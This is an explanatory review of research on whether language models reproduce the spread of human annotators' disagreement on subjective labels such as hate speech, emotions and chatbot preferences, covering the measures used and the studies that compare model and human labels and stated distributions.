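# Can language models reproduce human annotators' disagreement on subjective labels?

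## Why annotators disagree and how a match is measured

Annotation means attaching labels to data so that researchers can count what it contains or use it to train software such as content filters and chatbots. An annotator might mark a comment as hateful or harmless, name the emotion in a tweet, or pick the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Because any one person can make a mistake, organisers usually give the same item to several annotators, often three to five, and keep the label that most of them chose. They then treat this majority label as the single correct answer and discard the other votes.

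Majority voting makes sense for a question such as "Is 'learn' a verb?" (an example from Plank's 2022 paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*), but less sense for "Is this comment toxic?" A comment that three of five annotators call toxic gets the same label as one that all five call toxic, so the dataset loses the other two annotators' judgments.

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now do some of this labelling, and Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT did it more accurately than crowd workers (people paid online by the task). Accuracy there means matching a single right label for each item. A model that is accurate in this sense may not reproduce the label distribution, which is the share of people who choose each label. How much that matters depends on why people disagree.

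### Slips, gaps and values

Some disagreement is error, as when an annotator misreads the instructions, loses attention or clicks the wrong button. Plank coined the term "human label variation" for the disagreement that remains when annotators are doing their best, and preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all be right.

Careful annotators can disagree for several reasons. The instructions may be incomplete. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, a 2026 paper on evaluating subjectivity, gives the example of "Berlin decided ...", where some annotators will mark a place and others an organisation unless the instructions specify how to label a city's name when it stands for a government. The text may also lack context. Whether a comment with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator often cannot know. Finally, two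 people who understand both the task and the text may judge it differently because their experiences or values differ.

These causes call for different responses. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, recommends clearer instructions when the existing ones are inadequate or the labels are subjective, and filtering or reprocessing the data when an item lacks the necessary information. Plank would rather keep the variation in subjective labels and learn from it.

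Disagreement can come from errors as well as from different valid readings. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed their own disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and allowed for different answers that everyone accepted as correct at the same time, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different readings that they still considered valid.

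Annotators disagree in much the same way when they judge chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of paired answers and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why. The most common cause was length. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53, and annotators differed in how much advice they preferred. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as complexity, verbosity or a vague request.

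How much annotators disagree on an item seems to depend partly on how they are asked to judge it, not only on the item itself. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators judged the same 720 pairs of chatbot answers twice, once by rating each answer alone and once by choosing between the two. The amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Each item had just two annotators, so the measure of disagreement per item is noisy, which would lower the correlation by itself. Still, the change of format alone seems to have moved much of the disagreement to different items.

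Plank argues, mostly on practical grounds, that training and testing on one answer per item rewards systems for being sure where people are not, and discards information the field paid for. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself"), go further and make the moral argument that datasets should preserve variation because it embodies human pluralism, whether or not it improves a model's performance. They concede that this costs more, and that telling real variation from error remains hard in practice. Telling them apart matters here because a model that matched raw human labels perfectly would also match the misclicks.

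### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

For some tasks, disagreement among annotators is undesirable. A platform enforcing its hate speech policy needs annotators to apply that policy whatever they think of it, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs their personal views. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the policy task prescriptive and the opinion task descriptive. Plainer names are "codebook" and "own-judgment".

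They also tested how much the choice matters. Sixty annotators, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and pairs of its members agreed 73.9% of the time. The second group followed detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. The third group got only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time, no more often than the first group.

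How annotators split on a post depends on their instructions, so a post does not have one human distribution for a model to reproduce. When annotators are told to follow a codebook, a split may reflect a poor codebook. Only tasks that ask for annotators' own judgment give a clear reason to reproduce the split. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets fit neither type, because their creators never decided whether they wanted annotators to give opinions or follow rules.

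### Why a model's answers might need to match a population

The aim of much of this research is to make models what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls distributionally pluralistic. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. If 60% of the population would call a comment hateful, the model should do so 60% of the time. The paper treats laying out every reasonable view in one reply and adopting a particular view on request as separate kinds of pluralism.

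Labels matter to this aim partly because they make it testable. A label set is short and the human votes are recorded, whereas for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Labels also shape chatbots, because developers commonly train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority labels and on every individual vote. Either way, the models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided people as on pairs where people agreed. Training on such scores pushes a chatbot about as strongly towards an answer that a bare majority likes as towards one that nearly everyone likes.

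Proponents of distributional pluralism acknowledge its limits. Someone has to choose which population the model should match, and the right choice is unclear for a general chatbot. A model that matches its population faithfully also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Developers who need tight control over a model's behaviour may not want its answers to vary at all.

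### Scoring one comment, then many

If 60% of people call a comment hateful and 40% do not, two people picked at random will agree 52% of the time. The probability that both choose "hateful" is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability that both choose "not hateful" is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which add up to 0.52. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is the share on one side times the share on the other, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It is highest, at 0.25, for an even split and falls to 0 when everybody agrees.

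Suppose a model outputs "hateful" every time. It matches the majority label and never contradicts itself. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two people agree with each other only 52% of the time. The model beats a human annotator on all the usual measures, but its output never reflects the 40% of people who disagree with the majority.

Total variation distance picks up the loss. Take the difference between the human share and the model's share for each label, ignore the signs, add the differences and halve the sum:

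½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4

A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) averages this distance over questions and groups of people to measure distributional alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers follow those of a stated group. If 60% of annotators chose "hateful", a model that output "hateful" on 60% of its runs would score 0, although each run would have a 40% chance of missing the majority label.

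A second measure, variance correlation, captures whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, adopt it from *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). It is the correlation, across items, between the variance of the human labels and the variance of the model's predicted labels. A model that scores high is useful for deciding which comments a person should review. The model that always outputs "hateful" has a variance of 0 on every item, so its correlation is undefined.

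Neither measure can replace the other. The pairs of comments below use figures from Ni and colleagues. Using two comments at a time makes the conflict between the measures easy to see, because a correlation over two items can only be +1 or −1.

| Share of people answering "hateful" | Share the model predicts | Average distance | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 10% and 20% | 0.30 | +1 |
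| 33% and 40% | 40% and 33% | 0.07 | −1 |
| 33% and 40% | 15% and 40% | 0.09 | +1 |

In the top row, the model correctly ranks the two comments by how contested they are but badly understates the disagreement on both. In the middle row, the distance is smallest, but the model ranks the comments in the wrong order. Variance also doesn't capture the direction of opinion. If 20% of people call a comment hateful and the model predicts 80%, the variances are identical but the distance is 0.6.

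Sampling error also limits how small the average distance can be. If five random people label the 60/40 comment, their split will differ from the population's by 0.17 on average, so even a model that gave the population's exact shares would show an average distance of 0.17. With a hundred annotators, the figure falls to about 0.04.

### Who disagrees with whom

Neither measure accounts for who cast which vote when it is applied to a whole pool of annotators. Suppose the 60% consists of 80% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size. A simulated panel could swap the two groups' rates and still score a distance of 0. Or suppose ten people label ten comments, and six of them call each comment hateful. The spread on each comment is the same whether those are the same six people every time, which would mean some people are stricter than others, or a different six each time. A simulation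 can therefore match the spread on each item but miss the differences between groups or each person's pattern across items.

Annotators do have personal patterns, but a single label reveals little of them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences relate and explained their choices. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, a classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Given the average of fifty labels and explanations from the same annotator, it was right 96% of the time.

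Differences between groups have drawn more research because age, gender and race are easy to record and put into a prompt, but they explain little of the variation in labels. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that annotators' recorded characteristics, in some cases including their attitudes and habits, accounted for at most 10.6% of the variance in labels in any of ten datasets. The same kind of analysis explained about 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. Hu and Collier's total variance included differences between texts, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, looked only at variation among labels on the same item. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of that variation in three datasets. Two annotators from the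 same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Those percentages are easy to misread, because a clear difference between groups can explain little of the variation between individuals. Suppose the people judging the 60/40 comment form two equal groups, and 65% of one group and 55% of the other label it "hateful". A pollster would report that ten-point gap, but group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in labels, and two people from the same group agree just one percentage point more often than two people from different groups. When the task is to predict one person's label, individual differences far outweigh the group difference. Averaging over many people reduces the individual differences but preserves the group difference, which is how Wang and colleagues explain why demographic signals appear in groups but hardly at all in individuals.

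The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a group average as a fact about each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) built demographic groups into a model that predicted the toxicity ratings of about 5,000 individual annotators. The model did no better than a version that assigned annotators to groups at random. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five labelling tasks and gave it either each annotator's age, gender, race and education or an identifying number. The attributes helped somewhat, but the number helped far more because it let the model learn each annotator's habits. For annotators absent from the training data, neither gave a meaningful gain over the text alone. The attributes had helped mainly with annotators whose combination of attributes was unusual enough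 to identify them.

Single demographic attributes may not be enough to explain why annotators disagree. *GRASP* (2023) found no pattern by age or gender alone in ratings of chatbot safety, but gender mattered a good deal within racial groups, with White men agreeing most among themselves and Asian women least. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such combinations in four datasets of harmful language, including combinations of annotator and text characteristics. In one dataset, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. When they split another dataset's annotators into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

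## Studies that compare single labels from models and people

The simplest way to test a model as an annotator is to give it the same texts and instructions as people, then count how often the labels match. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports one of the first systematic tests of this kind, run a few months after ChatGPT came out.

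### ChatGPT against crowd workers

Gilardi and colleagues used 6,183 texts, consisting of tweets and newspaper articles about content moderation (how social media sites screen what their users post) and tweets by members of the US Congress. They included some tweets from January 2023 in case the model had memorised older ones. Depending on the task, annotators decided whether a text was relevant to content moderation or to politics, which of six topics it covered, or its stance on repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. In two other tasks, they judged whether the text presented content moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of 14 policy frames it used.

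Everyone worked from the same codebooks. Trained political science students supplied the reference labels, two per text. Two experienced workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, also labelled each text. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, labelled each text four times, twice at a temperature of 1 and twice at 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so a model is more likely to repeat the same label at lower values.

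On average, the model's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. On relevance, its accuracy ranged from 83% for the Congress tweets to 59% for the 2023 tweets. Gilardi and colleagues also measured how often two annotators of the same kind gave the same label. Two crowd workers agreed 56% of the time, and two trained students agreed 79% of the time. Two runs of the model agreed 91% of the time at the higher temperature and 97% at the lower one.

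Gilardi and colleagues scored the model's accuracy only on texts where both students had chosen the same label. Their design therefore could not show that the model reproduced human disagreement, and they did not claim that it did. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, went back to the original data and found that the students had disagreed about relevance on 6% of the earlier content moderation tweets and 14% of those from 2023.

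Gilardi and colleagues also counted self-agreement as a merit, and suggested using a low temperature because it seemed to make the labels more consistent without making them less accurate. But a model that reproduced the 60/40 split on the comment from the previous section would agree with itself only 52% of the time, and would have looked unreliable by this standard. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets agreement between two different students (79%) against one model's agreement with itself (97%).

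Finally, these were codebook tasks, so there is little reason to want a model to copy the students' disagreements.

Later studies have mostly used the same measure. Denney and DiGiuseppe reran the relevance task with GPT-6 Luna, a current low-cost model, which scored 91% on the earlier content moderation tweets and 84% on the 2023 ones, compared with 70% and 59% for the 2023 model. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on the earlier tweets, using reference labels with a single answer for each tweet, even where the students had disagreed.

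Models, at least older ones, can do poorly on a task even when people agree closely on the labels. In *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025), three research assistants agreed about equally well on whether a news tweet was political and whether it mentioned a person to illustrate the story. With one prompt, GPT-4 found only about a tenth of the tweets that mentioned such a person, although it did well at identifying political tweets.

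### Disagreeing about the same texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make a much better case for the models, partly because they did not assume that the human label was right. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models labelled all the texts. The three researchers, who are PhD students, also labelled them all, using the same codebooks as the models and without discussing the texts with each other. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

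They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among the three people, alpha ranged from 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to about zero for emotive rhetoric in parliament. In the seven tasks where people agreed more, they averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with them. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. By this measure, a recent model agrees with a person about as well as another person does.

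The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as people. To show this, Nakamura and colleagues set one person aside, checked whether the other two agreed on a text, and compared each model's label with the first person's. They also measured disagreement among the 13 models with Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models answering yes. This is roughly the chance that two models picked at random give different labels, and its maximum value is 0.5.

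| | Seven tasks where people agreed more | Seven tasks where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the third person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches the third person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when all three people agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the people split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided the three people as on texts that did not. Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the three people, although their labels matched the three people's labels less well than the models' labels did. Even among five subject specialists, who labelled texts from two of the studies, pairs agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time on the texts where the models were most divided.

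This is good evidence that models can help find contested texts. It is much weaker evidence that they match the shares of people on each side, and the figures in the table suggest that they don't. With three people and two possible labels, any split is two against one, so when the other two disagree, the third person is always in the majority. The 66% and 65% are therefore how often a model gave the majority label on texts that split the people. Those averages are close to the people's two-to-one split, but the models didn't split that way on each text. If two-thirds of them had sided with the majority every time, two random models would have differed on 44% of these texts, but they differed on only about 25%. The 13 models behaved more like one extra annotator than like a varied group of people. On a typical split text, most of them gave the same label, and on a fair number of texts it was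 the minority's label.

Three people are also too few to show how a larger group would divide. A two-to-one vote could easily come from a population split 60/40 or 90/10.

Models may also disagree with each other about a text for different reasons than people do. In the task on emotive rhetoric, for example, it was unclear whether routine parliamentary thanks and praise should count. Models might disagree about a speech because of that ambiguity or because the weaker ones misread the speech. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether six features of a text, including its length, rare words and hedging, predicted disagreement. Only length had a statistically significant effect, and only for people. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, recommends having annotators mark the words that led them to a label, which could help explain why they disagree.

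Nakamura and colleagues want to find disagreement mainly so that researchers can reduce it. They rewrote the codebook for one task, which asked whether US officials' advice during Cold War crises dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64, though two small older models did worse than before. The annotators had written the new rules and had already labelled the same texts, which may have inflated their improvement. But crowd workers who got the new codebook also disagreed less than those who got the old one (0.29 against 0.42 on the Gini measure). Much of the original disagreement on this task therefore seems to have come from vague instructions.

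### Naming emotions

A better codebook is less likely to settle disagreement about what emotion a comment expresses. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Each of four models labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers treated the frequencies of a model's labels as its distribution, but warned that random sampling is not the same as people seeing a text differently.

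They compared the distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation distance, runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the dataset's own human labels, averaged 0.30. The spread of the four models' labels was also a poor guide to which comments people disagreed about. Its correlation with the spread of human labels was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

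Some of that distance is sampling error from having so few people per comment. Inoshita and colleagues also deliberately oversampled comments on which no two annotators shared a label. These made up a quarter of their sample but only 6% of the dataset. But sampling error doesn't easily explain the distances on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, which still averaged between 0.31 and 0.56 for the four models, against 0.10 for RoBERTa. The models often got the emotion itself wrong, as well as the spread. For instance, three of the four greatly overused "disapproval". They did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as approval and realisation.

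Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the models' answers more random, helped only a little. It cut GPT-5.4-mini's distance from 0.575 to 0.554. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from 0.547 to 0.454. It also had the lowest distance of the four models, which Inoshita and colleagues attribute to its cautious overuse of "neutral" rather than to better modeling of how people disagree. Adjusting the models' outputs using some of the human labels reduced the distance by at most 14%.

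RoBERTa's lead may be overstated, because the sampling description does not rule out that it was trained on some of the test comments. The other four models were small or inexpensive and were given a plain prompt, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

These findings conflict less with those of Nakamura and colleagues than they seem to. Inoshita and colleagues measured how much one model varies from run to run, whereas the rise in disagreement in the political science tasks was between different models. When Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven open models ten times on the same texts, only three changed their labels significantly more often on texts that divided people, and the other four showed no clear difference. One of the three, GPT-OSS-20B, changed its label on 41% of the texts that divided people and 11% of the others.

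### Changing how the question is asked

A close match between a model's labels and people's might still depend on task details that a researcher chose for convenience. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the same definitions in 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, which question came first when it answered them together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to give a confidence score.

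The median kappa between a model's labels was 0.91 when it repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. Agreement with the human majority label was lower, at 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and the design. The self-agreement that counted in ChatGPT's favour in 2023 therefore gives little assurance that a label would stay the same if the question were asked in another reasonable way.

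Task design affects people's labels too. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 annotators labelled the same tweets, each using one of five randomly assigned versions of the task. The share of hate speech labels was 26.8% when the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when annotators labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language.

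Reiter and colleagues compared the model and human results, leaving out the designs that asked for confidence because none of the human versions did. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech had a standard deviation across designs of 5.1 percentage points for models and 2.7 for people. For offensive language, the figures were 4.6 and 3.3. Putting the two questions together had opposite effects, lowering the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points and raising the models' share by 2.7.

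The comparison is not quite even, because the models sometimes saw six tweets at once and people never did. Each human figure also pools about 180 people, whose individual reactions to a design partly cancel out, while the model figure includes each model's own quirks. The result also concerns overall shares, not labels on individual tweets. For hate speech, the human majority labels on individual tweets from any two versions agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, though different people had voted in each version.

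Accuracy can stay level despite this kind of shift if a model makes fewer errors in one direction and more in the other. Pipal and colleagues found that giving models up to 100 tweets at a time changed accuracy by less than 2 points for six of their eight models. Reiter and colleagues found that grouping just six tweets lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. The two studies used different tasks and models, but both results could hold even for the same set of labels.

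A model's confidence score cannot replace trying several designs. Reiter and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence with the actual rate of agreement. The average gap was 7 to 10 percentage points for agreement with another run of the same model, and 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual human annotator. Asking for the score also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets that models labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

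## Studies that ask models to state the spread of human answers

A researcher can ask a model directly what percentage of people would call a comment hateful, instead of collecting labels and counting them. Most tests of this approach use opinion surveys, because a survey with many respondents gives a far more precise estimate of the human distribution than five annotators can.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

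Meister and colleagues compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. They measured the probability it gave each answer option as its next token (a word or piece of a word), had it write a string of 30 simulated answers such as "ABBBA...", and asked it to state percentages. They used 100 contentious questions from US surveys, 100 questions from international surveys chosen because countries differed most on them, and a set of their own, in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books.

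In persona prompting, the prompt named a group, such as Democrats, whose answers the model should match. Few-shot prompting also included the five most similar questions and that group's real answers.

Meister and colleagues also tested a model with a biased coin. They told it the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, so the prompt contained the correct distribution. The token probabilities were still far from that distribution, but the stated percentages and the strings of 30 flips were much closer. The survey results followed a similar pattern.

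| Method | Average distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, stated percentages | 0.226 |
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, string of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Claude 3 Opus, string of 30 answers | 0.325 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |

GPT-4's token probabilities predicted the spread of human answers less accurately than an equal split across the options, because they were concentrated on one or two options. Earlier studies that relied on token probabilities therefore underestimated models' ability to predict that spread.

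Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between stating and sampling. They measure it as the percentage by which the distance grows when a model writes a string instead of stating percentages. The gap was 44% for Claude 3 Opus and 9% for GPT-3.5. Some of it is sampling error, since 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would be at an average distance of 0.115 from it. If the two errors are roughly independent, sampling error alone would raise GPT-3.5's distance from 0.291 to about 0.31, close to the 0.318 it scored. It would raise Claude 3 Opus's distance only to about 0.25, so most of that model's gap seems real.

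Later results are mostly similar. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models matched people more closely when asked to state a distribution than when sampled repeatedly, though models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to show the reverse. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models also matched a group's spread much better when asked for a distribution than when asked for single answers, but they were no better than a simple baseline at predicting individual respondents' answers.

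Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess the distributions for the two datasets of US opinions. GPT-4's stated percentages were closer to the actual distributions, with an average distance of 0.204 compared with 0.250 for the workers. The researchers did not find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

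The models' estimates also reflected stereotypes. Given a Democrat persona, the models estimated on average a 13% chance that a reader would be "very unlikely" to pick up a book, while the real figure among Democrats was 33%. They estimated 25% for "very likely", while the real figure was 12%. Showing the models real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error.

These are opinion surveys rather than labelling tasks, which probably makes them easier for models. A model's training text may well include poll results on abortion or immigration, but is unlikely to include any on whether a particular Reddit comment is hateful.

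### Where people agree and where they split

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which range from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and economic choices. A few involve judging a text, such as rating jokes. They scored each model against a guess that gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ equal guess's distance)

A perfect match scores 100 and the equal guess scores 0. For a comment that 60% of people call hateful, the equal guess of 50% is at a distance of 0.1 from the human answer. A model that states 64% is at a distance of 0.04 and scores 60, while one that states 100% is at a distance of 0.4 and scores −300. To limit such extreme scores, Hu and colleagues divide the model's distance by the equal guess's average distance over the whole dataset, rather than by its distance on the single question.

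The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning didn't help, and Claude's score fell to 39.46 when it reasoned first. Results on the joke ratings were among the worst, and even the leading models often scored below the equal guess. On questions chosen because groups differed on them, the five models tested scored 1 to 5 points lower when asked about a specific group instead of the general population.

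Hu and colleagues also studied instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. Across 13 pairs of models, it raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, and tuning began to lower scores at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. This measure of spread runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. With two options, 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24, so the 60/40 comment is well within the range where tuning lowered scores.

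Their explanation is that base models learn to spread probability over everything people write, while preference training rewards settling on one well-liked answer. This is plausible, but the comparison has two problems. A base model that spread its probability fairly evenly on every question would also do well where people disagree, even if it couldn't distinguish those questions from others. Hu and colleagues also took token probabilities from the base models but stated percentages from the tuned ones, so the method changed along with the training.

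Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, used token probabilities to compare models with and without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning worsened the match to the spread of human answers in 20 of 21 comparisons, covering three model families and seven datasets. But token probabilities gave poor results for tuned models in the survey tests, so this result probably overstates how much tuning harms a model's ability to state the spread when asked.

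Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and newer models are not clearly better at reproducing spread. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reran 15 social science studies with simulated participants. Three frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, distorted the spread of answers more than a much smaller open model did, and in one study their simulated participants showed no variation within each condition. A model that fails to simulate the spread of answers might still state a reasonable distribution when asked for one.

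### Hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers

Ni and colleagues ran the closest test on actual labels. They gave models the original annotation guidelines and asked what share of annotators would say yes. The tasks covered hate speech, three yes-or-no questions about emotion (whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous feelings) and which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. For each task they used 1,000 random items and another 200 contested ones, where the minority was at least two annotators and between a third and a half of the total.

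Stated percentages were closer than sampled labels to the spread of human answers in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons on the random items and 98.3% on the contested ones. Sampled labels were better only at identifying the majority label.

The comparison was unfair to sampling, however, because Ni and colleagues collected the sampled labels by asking ten times for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that did this perfectly would give the same answer every time and miss the minority. The result is a good reason not to infer disagreement from repeated majority guesses, but it doesn't show how well a model would do if asked to answer as one annotator picked at random.

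Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, including DeBERTa, to predict the share of annotators who said yes, using 1,250 to 2,000 labelled items per task. The table shows the variance correlation on random items, which measures how well predicted disagreement tracked real disagreement. The first column shows the best result from 30 combinations of model and prompt for each task, which gives the prompted models an advantage.

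| Task | Best prompted model | DeBERTa, trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| More helpful chatbot answer | 0.23 | 0.02 |

No method did well on chatbot answers, even though these labels matter most for training chatbots. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in disagreement, and training on human labels gave almost nothing. One possible reason is that this disagreement is unstable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev changed the rating format, much of it seemed to move to other pairs.

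### A guess of 50%

Answering "50%" every time works surprisingly well on the contested items. The minority share on these items is always between a third and a half, so the guess is off by at most 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.167. The limit is lower for the emotion comments. At most five people labelled each one, so a vote with two dissenters must be 2–2 or 3–2, and the guess is off by at most 0.1.

Averaged over model sizes, the prompted models had errors between 0.19 and 0.29. Only five of the 150 combinations of model, prompt and task had an error below 0.167. All five were on emotion comments, where no error was below 0.15, so none of the 150 combinations beat the constant guess.

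The constant guess works only because Ni and colleagues chose items on which people split, which someone labelling new comments wouldn't know beforehand. It misses by 0.5 on a comment that everyone finds harmless, and because it never changes, it can't help identify contested comments. The selection can also make sensible predictions look wrong. If a model predicts a share of 20% for a certain kind of comment and is right on average, it will still look wrong on the selected comments that happened to come out at 40%.

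So a small distance on contested items may just mean that a model predicts something near the middle for most items. The small trained models had probably learned to do this for almost every pair of chatbot answers. Their distance on contested pairs was only about 0.1, smaller than any prompted model's, but their variance correlation on that task was close to zero.

Ni and colleagues' best-known finding is that reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers to write long reasoning first, do worse on contested items. They beat ordinary assistants built on the same base models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. But the assistants came in two versions, one answering immediately and one told to reason step by step. When the prompt contained no examples, the reasoning models' average distance was larger than the step-by-step assistants' on all five tasks, but smaller than the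 immediate-answer assistants' on four. Writing out some reasoning therefore appears to help, and the harm seems to come from the reasoning models' training.

Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the assistant DeepSeek-V3 gave very different percentages. R1's answers tended to rest on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way, while V3's allowed for differences in annotators' backgrounds. V3's percentages were also usually closer to 50%, which would have improved its results on contested items whether or not its answers reflected the reasons for the disagreement.

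### Why examples help in one study and not another

In the survey tests, few-shot prompting brought every model's estimates closer to the spread of human answers, except GPT-3.5's. In the labeling tests, it improved the match in 80% of comparisons on random hate speech items but worsened it in every comparison on chatbot answers. Ni and colleagues couldn't explain the mixed results.

The most likely reason is that the examples contained different information. Meister and colleagues picked the five questions most similar to the one being asked and showed how the same group had answered them, which nearly reveals the answer. Ni and colleagues used a fixed set of five items per task, balanced between yes, no and split votes. These examples show what an answer should look like but give little information about the comment being labeled, and they may lead the model to expect yes and no to be equally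 common when they aren't.

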